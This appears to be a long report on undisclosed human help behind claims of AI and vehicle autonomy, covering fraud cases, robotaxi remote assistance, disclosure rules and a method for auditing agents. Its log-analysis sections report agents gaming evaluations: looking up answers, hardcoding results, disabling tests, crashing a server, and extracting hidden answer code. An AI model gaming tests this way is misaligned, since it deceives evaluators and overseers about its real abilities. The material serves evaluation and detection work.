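Human help can also be an idea that reaches the developer before a run begins. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Live Science reported the resulting dispute in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. It also says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

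The dispute affects what the proof shows about the agents, but not whether the proof is correct, since a computer has checked it. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied the method, even if the agents did all the work of carrying it out. The instructions OpenAI's staff gave the agents would show whether they included the method, but not whether the model had learned it in training, so OpenAI would also have to document what data it trained the model on and when.

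### Workers whom customers could not see

All these developers disclosed at least some human help. US authorities allege that Nate, a shopping app, concealed nearly all of the human help it used. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed purchases on shopping websites. According to a *Complaint* (2025) by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an investor asked in February 2020 how often a human needed to get involved. Saniger replied that the success rate for "the automation piece only" was 93% to 97% if customers were representative of the entire world, and above 99% for the company's target audiences.

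The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders by hand at the time. In June 2021, an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York puts the rate at "effectively zero percent" in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* and describes hundreds of contractors in a call centre in the Philippines. Late in 2021, Nate began using simple bots for some purchases.

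The alleged concealment extended to demonstrations, where engineers stood by to complete test purchases. Saniger gave them the email addresses of potential investors so that workers could process those people's later orders promptly. He also restricted access to the dashboard that showed the automation rate. The law firm Quinn Emanuel adds that, after a news article questioned the technology in June 2022, he allegedly still said that people handled purchases only in certain "edge cases".

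Nate closed in January 2023. Saniger pleaded not guilty to the criminal charges in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and a court released him on a $250,000 bond. If the allegations are true, the investor asked the right question and got a precise but false answer that included conditions. Trying the app would not have revealed that the answer was false, because the purchase went through.

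The SEC also acted against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders, over what the law firm Weil summarises as misleading statements about its AI speech recognition. In a January 2025 settlement order, the SEC found that most orders still needed human intervention, although Presto had claimed to eliminate human order-taking. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. Inquirer POP!'s *Former CEO charged with fraud for faking AI* cites a 2023 Bloomberg report that Presto relied on outsourced workers for 70% of its orders. Even if that figure was accurate, some orders went through without a person, so Presto's system did more of the work than Nate's allegedly did.

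Human help is harder to notice with robots because the audience can see a machine doing the work. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks and chatted with guests at an event near Los Angeles, and many people who watched the videos thought the robots were autonomous. Bloomberg reported a few days later that people had controlled some of the robots' capabilities remotely. The videos showed that the hardware could pour drinks, but they were poor evidence that it could work without an operator, who may have been supplying the judgement as well as the movements. An operator who does both gives more help than a remote assistant who only advises a driverless car.

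### A minimal record of human help

A developer could record each human intervention in one line that states who helped, when, why, what information the agent received, and whether the run would have failed without the help. Here is such a record for the iPhone app, reconstructed from what Kapoor and colleagues report. The last column is an estimate.

| Who and when | Why | Information passed | Failure without it? |
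|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the run | The agent needed a computer and accounts | Credentials and instructions | Yes |
| Evaluator, during the run | The harness crashed | None | Probably |
| Evaluator, during the run | Apple blocks software from approving security prompts | Permission to proceed | Probably |
| Team member, during the run | The agent couldn't find its credentials | A suggestion to reuse them | Unclear |
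| Evaluator, before release | A person had to approve publication | Permission to publish | Yes, the app would have stayed unpublished |

The information column is the most important for judging how much of the thinking the agent did. A restart may take ten minutes and give the agent no information about its task, while a mathematician can type "try the earlier strategy again" in five seconds and save the agent hours on a dead end. A record of only the number and length of interventions would make the restart look like the greater help.

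The record should also list help given after a run, such as choosing the best of several attempts or throwing out wrong answers. For OpenAI's First Proof entry, the record would show which proofs people selected and how many they chose from. It should include the agent's questions too, but developers shouldn't treat every question as a failure, because that would give agents a reason to make up information, such as a telephone number, instead of asking for it.

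A long coding project might need hundreds of lines. The harness can fill in most of them, since it already stores the messages people send to the agent. It can't record a conversation between two engineers that led one of them to change the instructions, so someone has to add that by hand. A dishonest company could also leave lines out, which is why the organisers of First Proof chose to run the second round themselves.

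### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Researchers can test whether an intervention was essential by saving the state of the agent and its environment just before a person stepped in, then continuing from there many times, half with the help and half without. If the agent succeeded in 18 of 20 runs with the help and 17 of 20 without it, the developer could fairly call the intervention minor. If it succeeded in 18 of 20 with the help and only 2 of 20 without it, the headline claim should mention the person's help.

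This works for software in a closed environment, but nobody can reset Apple's review process, and mathematical problems are hard to reuse. Once someone publishes the answers, as the First Proof organisers did on 13 February 2026, an agent with web access may find them. OpenAI now believes it can solve problems of this kind with a simple prompting strategy, according to The Stack. It could test this by giving one model a new set of unpublished problems twice, once with the kind of human guidance it used in February and once with only the simple prompt. The difference in the number of correct proofs would show how much the guidance contributes.

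Whether an approval that the rules require should count against autonomy depends on the claim, so experiments can't settle it. The approval counts against the claim that publishing apps no longer needs people, but not against the claim that an agent can prepare an app that Apple will accept. A developer can serve readers interested in either claim by reporting one avoidable intervention, five interventions in total, and eight hours of setup.

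## Whether declared domains have kept claims honest in driving

A developer can publish every intervention and still sell the product under a name that overstates what it can do. Carmakers have had standard terms for a system's limits and its dependence on people since 2014, so driving has the longest record of whether companies use such terms honestly. That record is mixed. The cases differ in whether the company published its operating conditions, whether it included human support in them, and whether outsiders could check.

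### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016, Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through streets and along a highway, stopping at a red light and starting again when the light turned green. According to a caption, the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and wasn't doing anything. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the video on Twitter as evidence that "Tesla drives itself".

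In July 2022 testimony for a lawsuit over a fatal crash, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company had made its 2016 video promoting self-driving. According to Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, he said the car was not driving itself with technology that Tesla had deployed. The system that customers had could not stop at a red light. *Tesla engineer testifies that 2016 video promoting self-driving was faked* adds that the car followed a predetermined route with the help of 3D mapping. Boing Boing (2023) reported that human drivers intervened to take control, and Fortune (2023) that the car made mistakes and crashed into a fence on test runs along the route.

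Elluswamy's defence was that Tesla meant to show what was possible to build, and "not to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016". That aim would be fair for a best-case demonstration with a full record, but Tesla published no record and wrote its caption in the present tense. One more sentence would have corrected the impression, by saying that the car was driving a route Tesla had mapped beforehand, after failed attempts, with software customers couldn't buy.

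The video stated no operating conditions. Its only claim about human support concerned the person on screen, and it left out the mapping and the failed runs. Outsiders had no way to check until an engineer testified under oath in a court case nearly six years later.

### California's disengagement reports

To get comparable figures, California required companies testing automated vehicles on its public roads to report their *disengagements* to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) every year. The rule defined a disengagement as switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because safety required the test driver to take over at once. Journalists often divided each company's test miles by its disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

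The ranking was unreliable because each company had to judge for itself when safety had required a takeover. Suppose two companies test identical cars, and each company's drivers take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. One company reports all 100, or one per 1,000 miles. The other replays each takeover in a simulator, finds that the car would have hit something in only ten, and reports one per 10,000 miles, which makes its car look ten times as good. A company could also improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

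A larger gap was that the reports left out the robotaxis the public was riding in, because California DMV did not require disengagement reports for vehicles operating under deployment permits. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, but these were in prototypes with a driver at the wheel.

The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. In its published reasons, it complained of overreporting of "routine, non-safety deactivations". Companies must instead report cases in which a test driver took over because of a system failure that affected the driving. They must also report hard braking and immobilised vehicles, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to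 issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech.

These measures are harder to manipulate because a police officer decides whether to write a notice, and other drivers can see a car stuck across a junction. The new system-failure count may miss some useful cases, though. The DMV aligned it with SAE International's J3016, which treats such a failure as a malfunction, so a takeover might not count if the system chose a bad lane but had not malfunctioned. The data might also leave out cars that would have got stuck without quick advice from a remote assistant.

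### How often remote staff help

The companies that run driverless cars have said the least about that kind of help. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave figures only under pressure. In November 2023, shortly after California suspended its driverless permits, The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then the chief executive, replied that this was how often a car opened a session with a remote assistant. He wrote that the car often resolved the problem before anyone looked, and that cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time.

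The two figures are compatible. At an average of 12 mph, a car takes 20 minutes to cover four miles, and 3% of that is 36 seconds. Cruise's cars could therefore need a person every few miles and still drive alone 97% of the time, so a sceptic and Cruise could each cite the figure that suited them. Anyone judging the cars' independence would need both, and would also want to know how many trips could have finished without help.

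In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote assistants stepped in and how often this changed what the car did. None of them gave a figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Their published letters (2026) give various reasons:

- Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, wrote that the frequency "varies".
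- May Mobility argued that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead.
- Motional wrote that unusual stationary obstacles had accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and now accounted for about 6%. This could mean far fewer requests for help, or the same number about other things.
- Tesla's letter skips the question, and cites trade secrets for what it left out.
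- Waymo called the figure confidential and "not material to understanding the performance" of its system.

May Mobility has a point, since disengagement figures did mislead people. But the companies could agree on a definition, as they already have for remote assistance itself. Under an industry consortium's guidance, a remote assistant supplies information or advice while the car remains responsible for the driving.

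Waymo's letter describes an arrangement of this kind. The car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, an assistant answers within seconds, and the car can follow or reject the advice. Most of the time, the car resolves the question before the answer arrives. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that would let a specially trained assistant move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but nobody has used it outside training. In Tesla's robotaxi service, by contrast, staff may as a last resort take control of a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 mph.

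Waymo did disclose enough to set a ceiling on the labour involved. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, for more than 3,000 cars that drive over 4 million miles a week. If all 70 were busy every minute of the week, they would supply

70 × 168 hours = 11,760 hours of help

or at most about 11 seconds per mile. The true figure is probably well below that, since nobody is busy all the time and some of the requests are about matters such as whether a car is clean. But Cruise's 2% to 4% works out at 6 to 12 seconds per mile at 12 mph, so the staffing figure alone doesn't show that Waymo's cars need less help than Cruise's did. Nor does it show how often they ask. Eleven seconds per mile could be a glance at every junction or one two-minute rescue per ten-mile trip.

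Even a few seconds of advice can also affect safety. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. Waymo wrote in its letter that the car can reject suggestions, but it didn't reject this one. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, had audited Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it met the industry's definition of remote assistance. The audit was an outside check on what kind of help Waymo's staff give, but the public still doesn't know how much help they give.

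### California's case against two names

Tesla has sold driver assistance as "Autopilot" since 2014 and as "Full Self-Driving" since 2016. Both require the driver to watch the road. In November 2023, the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with these names and with a sentence on its website describing a system designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

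According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023), Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years and implicitly approved them, and that the constitutional right to free speech protected the names. An administrative law judge rejected Tesla's case after a five-day hearing in 2025. Electrek (2026) quotes the judge's finding that the names followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

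The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV chose a milder penalty in December 2025, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension took effect. By 17 February 2026, Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that the company would keep both licences. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Tesla has since sued to overturn the ruling, which it says baselessly portrays the company as a fraud, according to Heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

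"Supervised" is a minimal declaration of human support. A buyer learns that someone must watch the system, but not on which roads or in what weather it is likely to need help. The wording also depends on who enforces it. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe in October 2026, after Germany called the old name misleading, while American buyers still see "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

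Private lawsuits have had less effect so far. Buyers in California sued over Tesla's statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026, an appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class because they could not show that every buyer had seen the statement. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) notes that the ruling did not decide whether the statement was false, and Tesla denies the claims. Including a written operating domain with every sale would remove this difficulty, since every buyer would have received the same statement.

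### Britain's marketing offences

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created two offences. Section 78 bars a business from using a restricted term to promote a vehicle to users in Great Britain unless the vehicle is authorised as self-driving. A business has a defence if it did not mean to suggest self-driving and could not reasonably have given that impression. Section 79 covers other claims that mislead people about whether a vehicle can drive itself. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* warns that a company's officers can be guilty as well as the company, and the government can ask a court for an injunction before an offence takes place.

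Section 78 had no practical effect for two years because the government had not specified any terms (Morgan Lewis, 2026). In July 2026 the government adopted regulations that reserve eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless", "autonomous" and "automated driving". The regulations come into force on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*), so as of December 2026 nobody has committed the offence and there is no evidence of how it affects marketing.

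The rule is easy to check because anyone can compare an advertisement with the list of authorised vehicles. It also leaves the difficult technical judgement, which a customer could never make, to the authority that approves the vehicle. But an advertisement could still call a car "self-driving" without mentioning that it is authorised only for motorways, unless the omission was misleading enough to fall under section 79.

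### A service in a stated area and a product with a general name

| Case | Conditions published | Human support included | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's 2016 video | None | Only the person on screen | Sworn testimony, nearly six years later |
| Disengagement reports | A count, without a full ODD | Test drivers' takeovers, as each company judged them | The state received the reports, but none for deployed services |
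| Waymo's service | The service area | Kind of help and number of staff, but not frequency | Audit; official data on rides and crashes |
| "Full Self-Driving" | None in the name | At first denied, later "Supervised" | State ruling on the wording |

Waymo comes closest to declaring a domain, and its claims have held up best. Passengers can see on a map where the service operates and can't order a ride outside that area. California's utilities regulator publishes figures on the trips, including some that a company would be unlikely to advertise. Hubbard (2026) used these figures in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* to report 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026 and to show that nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger.

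Waymo's claims may be more honest than Tesla's because of who has to deal with a failure, and not only because Waymo publishes a map. Waymo runs its own cars, so when one leaves its domain or gets stuck, Waymo has to send help, calm the passenger and answer the police. It has a strong reason to know the limits and enforce them. When Tesla sells a driver-assistance system, the buyer is at the wheel and deals with whatever the system can't. The seller therefore risks much less by describing the system generously, at least until a regulator objects. Waymo's responsibility for failures may also be why it publishes the map.

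Self-driving cars can meet unexpected situations even inside a well-marked area. By August 2026 Waymo was in 15 American cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). This supports Ryan and McDermid's doubts about lists of conditions. The map is still honest, because Waymo uses it to show where it will take responsibility for a trip, not to promise that every trip will be smooth.

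In these cases, companies disclosed what someone could compel them to disclose. When a senator wrote to seven companies, which could answer as they liked, none gave figures on how often humans helped. Under threat of a 30-day sales ban, a company dropped a 12-year-old product name in about two months. A detailed account of the 2016 video emerged only when a witness was questioned under oath. No company published a complete domain, including human support, and had outsiders check every part of it, so driving can't show whether that would be enough to keep claims honest, but it does show that companies left out human support when they were free to.

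### What carries over to software agents

The clearest lesson for agents is that someone other than the seller should define what counts as an intervention. Tesla's published safety statistics again show why. They count a crash against the system if it was active within five seconds of the impact, whereas the federal reporting order uses 30 seconds, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If a driver takes over and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's statistics leave out the crash even though it falls within the federal window. A seller of refund agents could make a similar choice by counting an employee's correction only if it came before the reply was sent.

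Reporting should also continue after release, since California's figures stopped when customers started to depend on the cars. The claim should also cover remote help, which SAE International's levels leave out, and include how often it is used and how many staff provide it.

Other parts of the system for driving have no equivalent for most AI agents. Cars fail on public roads, in front of witnesses and police, whereas a refund agent fails in a private inbox, where the shop may be the only one to find out, if it does. The DMV could threaten Tesla because selling cars requires a licence, and under the new rules it can restrict a fleet's size, speed or weather conditions. Selling a refund agent requires no licence, and Utah's agreements with the prescribing companies come close to licensing only because medicine was already a licensed profession. For most agents, the nearest substitute is a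 large customer or a payment company that refuses to deal with a seller who won't disclose.

Software also changes faster than these institutions work. California took from November 2023 to December 2025 to decide its case about two names, and Britain took two years to choose eight words. A developer may replace an agent's model several times in that period. A ruling on a product's name would still apply to the new version, but a tested success rate wouldn't. Developers can retest faster than carmakers, though, for example by rerunning a thousand old refund requests on the new version overnight.

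### Testing whether declarations improve honesty

Britain's new rules offer a chance to measure something that driving has lacked, a change in what companies may say without a change in the cars. Researchers could ask owners of driver-assistance systems whether they may stop watching the road, before and after 7 January 2027, in Britain and in a country that keeps its old rules. If the share who wrongly answered yes fell from 30% to 18% in Britain and from 30% to 25% in the other country, the estimated effect would be

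(18 − 30) − (25 − 30) = −7 percentage points

This would test only restricted words, though, which are a small part of a declared domain. A marketplace that sells agents to businesses could run a better experiment. It would require a written operating domain from a random half of new sellers and let the others advertise as they do now. Independent testers would try every agent on requests from real customers, with only the human help the seller had mentioned, and compare its success rate with the advertised one. If sellers with a written domain overstated their success rates by three percentage points on average and the others by 15, the requirement would be working.

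Random assignment matters because honest sellers are more likely to volunteer a declaration, so comparing volunteers with everyone else would make declarations look more effective than they are. The testers would also have to record coverage, in case sellers closed the gap by declaring very narrow domains.

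## How an outside evaluator can detect hidden support

Independent testers in a marketplace for agents would need to detect help that a seller hadn't mentioned and might not know about. Psychologists in Berlin faced such a case in 1904. A retired teacher, Wilhelm von Osten, was exhibiting a horse called Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of 13 people, including a circus manager and the director of the zoo, watched for tricks and found none.

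The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions instead of watching more closely. He had people ask questions without knowing the answers, for instance by holding up a card that only the horse could see. He also fitted Hans with blinkers that hid the questioner. Hans was right most of the time when the questioner knew the answer, and less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and unintentionally raised their heads when the taps reached the right number, which was Hans's cue to stop.

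Von Osten did not realize he was helping his horse, so his honest assurance that nobody was helping it could not settle the question. Someone demonstrating an AI agent can also help it unintentionally, for example by typing "please check again" only after wrong decisions. The remedy is the same as with the horse: whoever interacts with the agent during a test should not know the right answers.

### An audit in six steps

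An auditor can look for support in the following order. The cheaper steps come first, and they tell the auditor what to remove later.

| Step | What it can reveal | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the declared domain and all attempts | Discarded failures; limits chosen after the results | Dated documents, run records, bills for the model |
| 2. Inspect logs and message channels | Hints, approvals, looked-up answers | Complete logs; staff messages and remote-access records |
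| 3. Rerun in a fresh environment | Stored answers, cleaned data, leftover files | A working copy of the agent |
| 4. Remove supports one at a time | How much each support contributes | Control of instructions, tools and staff |
| 5. Vary conditions inside and just outside the domain | Rehearsed tasks; limits that nothing enforces | Permission to send new requests |
| 6. Cut off or delay human contact | People working during the run | Control of the network or of the timing |

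### Every attempt, including the failures

Suppose a payment company hires an auditor before it lets the refund agent send money. The auditor asks for the one-page operating domain, with proof of its date, and for a record of every attempt.

The 20 correct decisions at the demonstration mean little without that record. If an agent gets one request in ten wrong and the developer rehearses ten times with different messages, the chance of at least one perfect set of 20 is

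1 − (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.73

The developer could leave the other nine rehearsals off the list, so the auditor should compare the list with the bills for the model. Under the declared limit of €0.50 per run, 20 runs cost at most €10. If the bill for that week was €400, the auditor can ask what else the agent was doing. A developer can defeat this check by rehearsing through another account or running the model on its own computers.

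The auditor should also keep incomplete runs, since a person may have abandoned some of them when they were going badly. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide from AISI and other research bodies, suggests that researchers remove incomplete runs when they prepare a set of logs. That makes sense for studying how a model behaves, but in this audit it would discard evidence.

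### Logs and message channels

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the contents of a log into inputs (everything the agent receives before it acts), execution (its reasoning, tool calls and errors) and outputs. The most common obstacle to a useful analysis is missing context, such as the instructions. To find human help, an auditor also needs to check channels that the harness doesn't record, including staff chat, support tickets and remote sessions on the agent's computer.

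Careful reading of an agent's logs can reveal shortcuts. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Princeton-led project that ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The researchers had language models search 1,634 of the logs for shortcuts and other problems, then checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. In eight cases on one benchmark, the agent had found the correct answer online. On two other benchmarks, agents wrote "plausible" results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests.

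The most serious problem the researchers found was in a harness from the official repository for τ-bench, the airline customer-service test. The harness's worked examples included questions from the test itself, which inflated the score, although nobody had hidden the answers there on purpose. The researchers discovered this only after they had paid for the runs, and they dropped the harness from their analysis.

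The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, searched its own old logs in 2025. Hamin and Edelman describe two kinds of cheating that the search found. In *solution contamination*, the agent gets hold of information that gives the answer away. In *grader gaming*, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task. These are the shares of logs in which cheating produced a success:

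| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | Looked up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks in order to pass the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed a server instead of exploiting the specified flaw | 4.8% |

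People confirmed every case in the table, but CAISI warns that its search may have missed others, so the figures are lower limits. Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. The table also covers older models. In June 2026, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

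Reading a few logs at random will usually miss rare help. Suppose a person secretly helped in 10 of the refund agent's 1,000 runs, and the auditor reads 50 of them. The auditor has about a 40% chance of reading even one of the ten. A language model can search all 1,000. If it flags 90% of the runs with help and 2% of the others, the auditor has about 29 logs to read, nine of which contain help. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with a search that flags too many runs, which a person can correct afterwards, and telling the searching model what the intended solution was.

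Dubois and colleagues suggest looking first for signs such as a success in suspiciously few steps, which may mean that the agent found a shortcut, or an agent that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones. Searching for particular words isn't enough. When they searched for refusals using phrases such as "sorry", they missed clear refusals that were worded differently. They also advise checking a sample of the logs that the search did not flag, because that is the only way to learn how much it misses.

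Response times can also reveal hidden human help. If the refund agent's policy tool normally replies in two seconds but takes 90 seconds on awkward cases, and the slow replies come only during office hours, a person may be typing them. A developer can defeat this check by making every reply equally slow, or defeat this whole step by editing the logs. The auditor can guard against editing by recording the agent's traffic independently, and the next step is to run the agent somewhere the developer doesn't control.

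### A fresh environment and new tasks

Rerunning the agent on a new computer with new accounts removes saved answers, cleaned-up records and notes from earlier attempts, but not help that is built into the agent's own software. The flawed τ-bench harness contained leaked questions and would have produced the same inflated score on any machine, so the auditor also needs new tasks. The model may also have changed between runs. The leaderboard's researchers found that some suppliers replace a model without notice and keep the same name, so a different result on the rerun doesn't by itself prove that the agent had help the first time.

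Kirgis and colleagues went furthest in finding new tasks. They used research questions from two unpublished papers, so nobody could look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and the evaluators didn't adapt the harness to either question. Although the researchers rejected both of the papers the agents produced, Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents did all the engineering, including repairing rented computers that kept crashing, and that their first hypotheses resembled the researchers' own. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after weak tests. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that no useful signal existed.

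An audit should produce results like this one, which separates what the agents could do without answers to copy from what they couldn't. One weakness, which Pfungst would have recognised, is that the graders weren't blind and had already answered the questions in their own way.

Even this study doesn't list all its human help in one place. Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions, but mention elsewhere that people also supplied credentials and set up a code repository. This help probably came before the run, and nothing suggests that it affected the research. But an auditor would want a single list with times, which developers' announcements seldom include.

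For the refund agent, the auditor sets up a copy of a shop and draws new messages at random from its archive. The number needed depends on the claim. If the agent handles *n* requests without an error, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 20 requests this gives 13.9%, so an agent that gets about one request in seven wrong could have produced the same demonstration. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes 299 successes in a row, or 473 requests if the auditor plans to allow one error. The shop receives about 600 requests a month inside the domain, so it would take roughly two weeks to receive 299.

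The formula works for interventions as well as errors. If nobody has to help in 299 runs, the agent needs help in less than 1% of runs, at the same confidence. After only 20 runs without help, the agent could still need help as often as once every seven or eight runs.

### Removing preparation and human help

A rerun shows whether a result survives, but to find which support produced it, the auditor removes supports and measures how much performance falls. Scale AI, which tests models, once blocked agents' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. According to CAISI's *Background*, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that fall may have come from losing legitimate material on the site rather than copied answers. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit approved sites, because people doing that work would do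 the same.

Suppose an auditor tests the refund agent on 800 requests from inside the domain, randomly assigning 200 to each of four conditions. Depending on the condition, employees put the shop's policy into a standard form beforehand, may answer the agent's questions during the run, do both, or do neither. The graders don't know which condition produced each decision.

| | Employee may help | Nobody may help |
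|---|---|---|
| **Prepared policy** | 96% | 90% |
| **Policy as the shop wrote it** | 88% | 60% |

The written domain allows the preparation but no help inside the domain, so the 90% in the table is the figure to compare with the company's claim of at least 95%. With 180 correct decisions out of 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 85% to 94%, so the claim fails. A hidden helper would have made the claim look true. With the helper, the agent's rate is 96%, which gives it a 44% chance of getting 20 out of 20 at a demonstration, compared with 12% at its unaided rate.

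Taking away only the employee's help costs six percentage points, and taking away only the preparation costs eight. Someone who stopped there might expect the loss of both to cost 14 points, but it costs 36. The difference is the *interaction*, which is how much the effect of one support depends on the other:

(96 − 90) − (88 − 60) = 6 − 28 = −22 percentage points

The negative value means the supports partly replace each other. The employee prevents most of the mistakes the agent would make without a prepared policy, but has less to contribute when there is one because the agent has few questions to ask. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

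Removing supports one at a time can make an agent look more independent than it is, because when two supports do the same job, the agent can still rely on the one that remains. The auditor should also remove together any two supports that might do the same job. The number of combinations doubles with each added support, so testing every combination of five supports would take 6,400 runs (32 combinations at 200 requests each).

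The opposite pattern would be 90% with both supports and 60% with only one or neither. That would mean each support was useless without the other, as seems to have been true of the newer model and the tests in Carlini's compiler project.

A developer can defeat the test by disguising a support. If a "policy service" is really people answering questions, the auditor will treat it as an ordinary tool and leave it switched on.

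### Both sides of the boundary

An auditor can expose hidden support by changing the requests. Within the domain, the auditor can reword messages or move the order number to the end. If accuracy falls sharply, the developer may have tuned the agent to the original wording. The most useful tests of the domain's limits are pairs of nearly identical requests, one just inside a limit and one just outside. A €149 refund for a returned parcel should go through, and a €151 refund should go to the employee on duty. The same applies to messages of 499 and 501 words, or delivery records that are 23 and 25 hours old. If the agent pays a €151 refund that the customer is owed, the shop gets the right outcome, but either the company's written limit isn't being enforced or someone is making exceptions.

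Impossible tasks reveal even more. CAISI describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built versions of common benchmarks that no model could pass honestly, so any success was cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases. The auditor could similarly enter a fictitious order in a staff database that none of the agent's declared tools can read. If the agent's reply mentions the colour of the jacket in that order, a person or an undeclared tool must have supplied it.

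These tests fail if the developer can recognise the auditor's requests. Nate's founder allegedly passed on investors' email addresses so that workers could attend to their orders. The auditor should therefore send test messages from ordinary customer accounts at irregular times, mixed in with real customers' messages. The auditor needs the shop's cooperation to do this, but not the developer's.

### Cutting off the people

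DARPA, the US military's research agency, limited operators' contact with their robots at the finals of its Robotics Challenge in June 2015. The robots had to do jobs such as driving a vehicle, opening a door, turning a valve and climbing stairs while their operators sat out of sight. DARPA degraded communications to imitate a disaster site. When a robot was indoors, a slow connection stayed open, but the fast one that carried camera images worked only in short bursts, with gaps of up to 30 seconds.

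A robot that kept moving through a gap was controlling its own balance and limbs, because its operator couldn't see enough to guide each movement. The operator could still choose the next action over the slow connection. A good performance therefore showed independence for about half a minute at a time, but a person could still have made every important decision.

The length of the gap has to suit the task. Each of the refund agent's runs must end within ten minutes, so an evaluator can prevent staff from helping during a run by delaying all their messages by 30 minutes, without switching anything off. Handovers to the employee on duty would take longer, but the success rate inside the domain should stay the same. If it falls from 96% to 90%, as in the invented test, someone had been helping the agent during its runs.

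This requires control of the network, which the auditor lacks if the agent runs on the developer's servers. A sudden burst of work is a partial substitute. Suppose the auditor sends 60 requests at once, at three in the morning, for refunds averaging €40, which keeps the total below the daily limit. If an employee needs three minutes for each request, answering all 60 within ten minutes would take 18 people. A small company is unlikely to have that many waiting, but one with hundreds of contractors in a call centre might. A developer could also prevent the test by limiting requests per hour and describing the limit as a security measure.

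Cutting contact also doesn't reveal help that arrived before contact was cut. For example, it could not settle the Navier–Stokes dispute, which is about whether a mathematician's idea reached OpenAI before the agents started.

### The agent's own account

An evaluator can easily ask the agent whether anyone helped, but the answer is weak evidence because the agent can't report help it had no way of noticing. For example, if a person types the policy service's replies, the agent receives them in the same form as replies from a computer.

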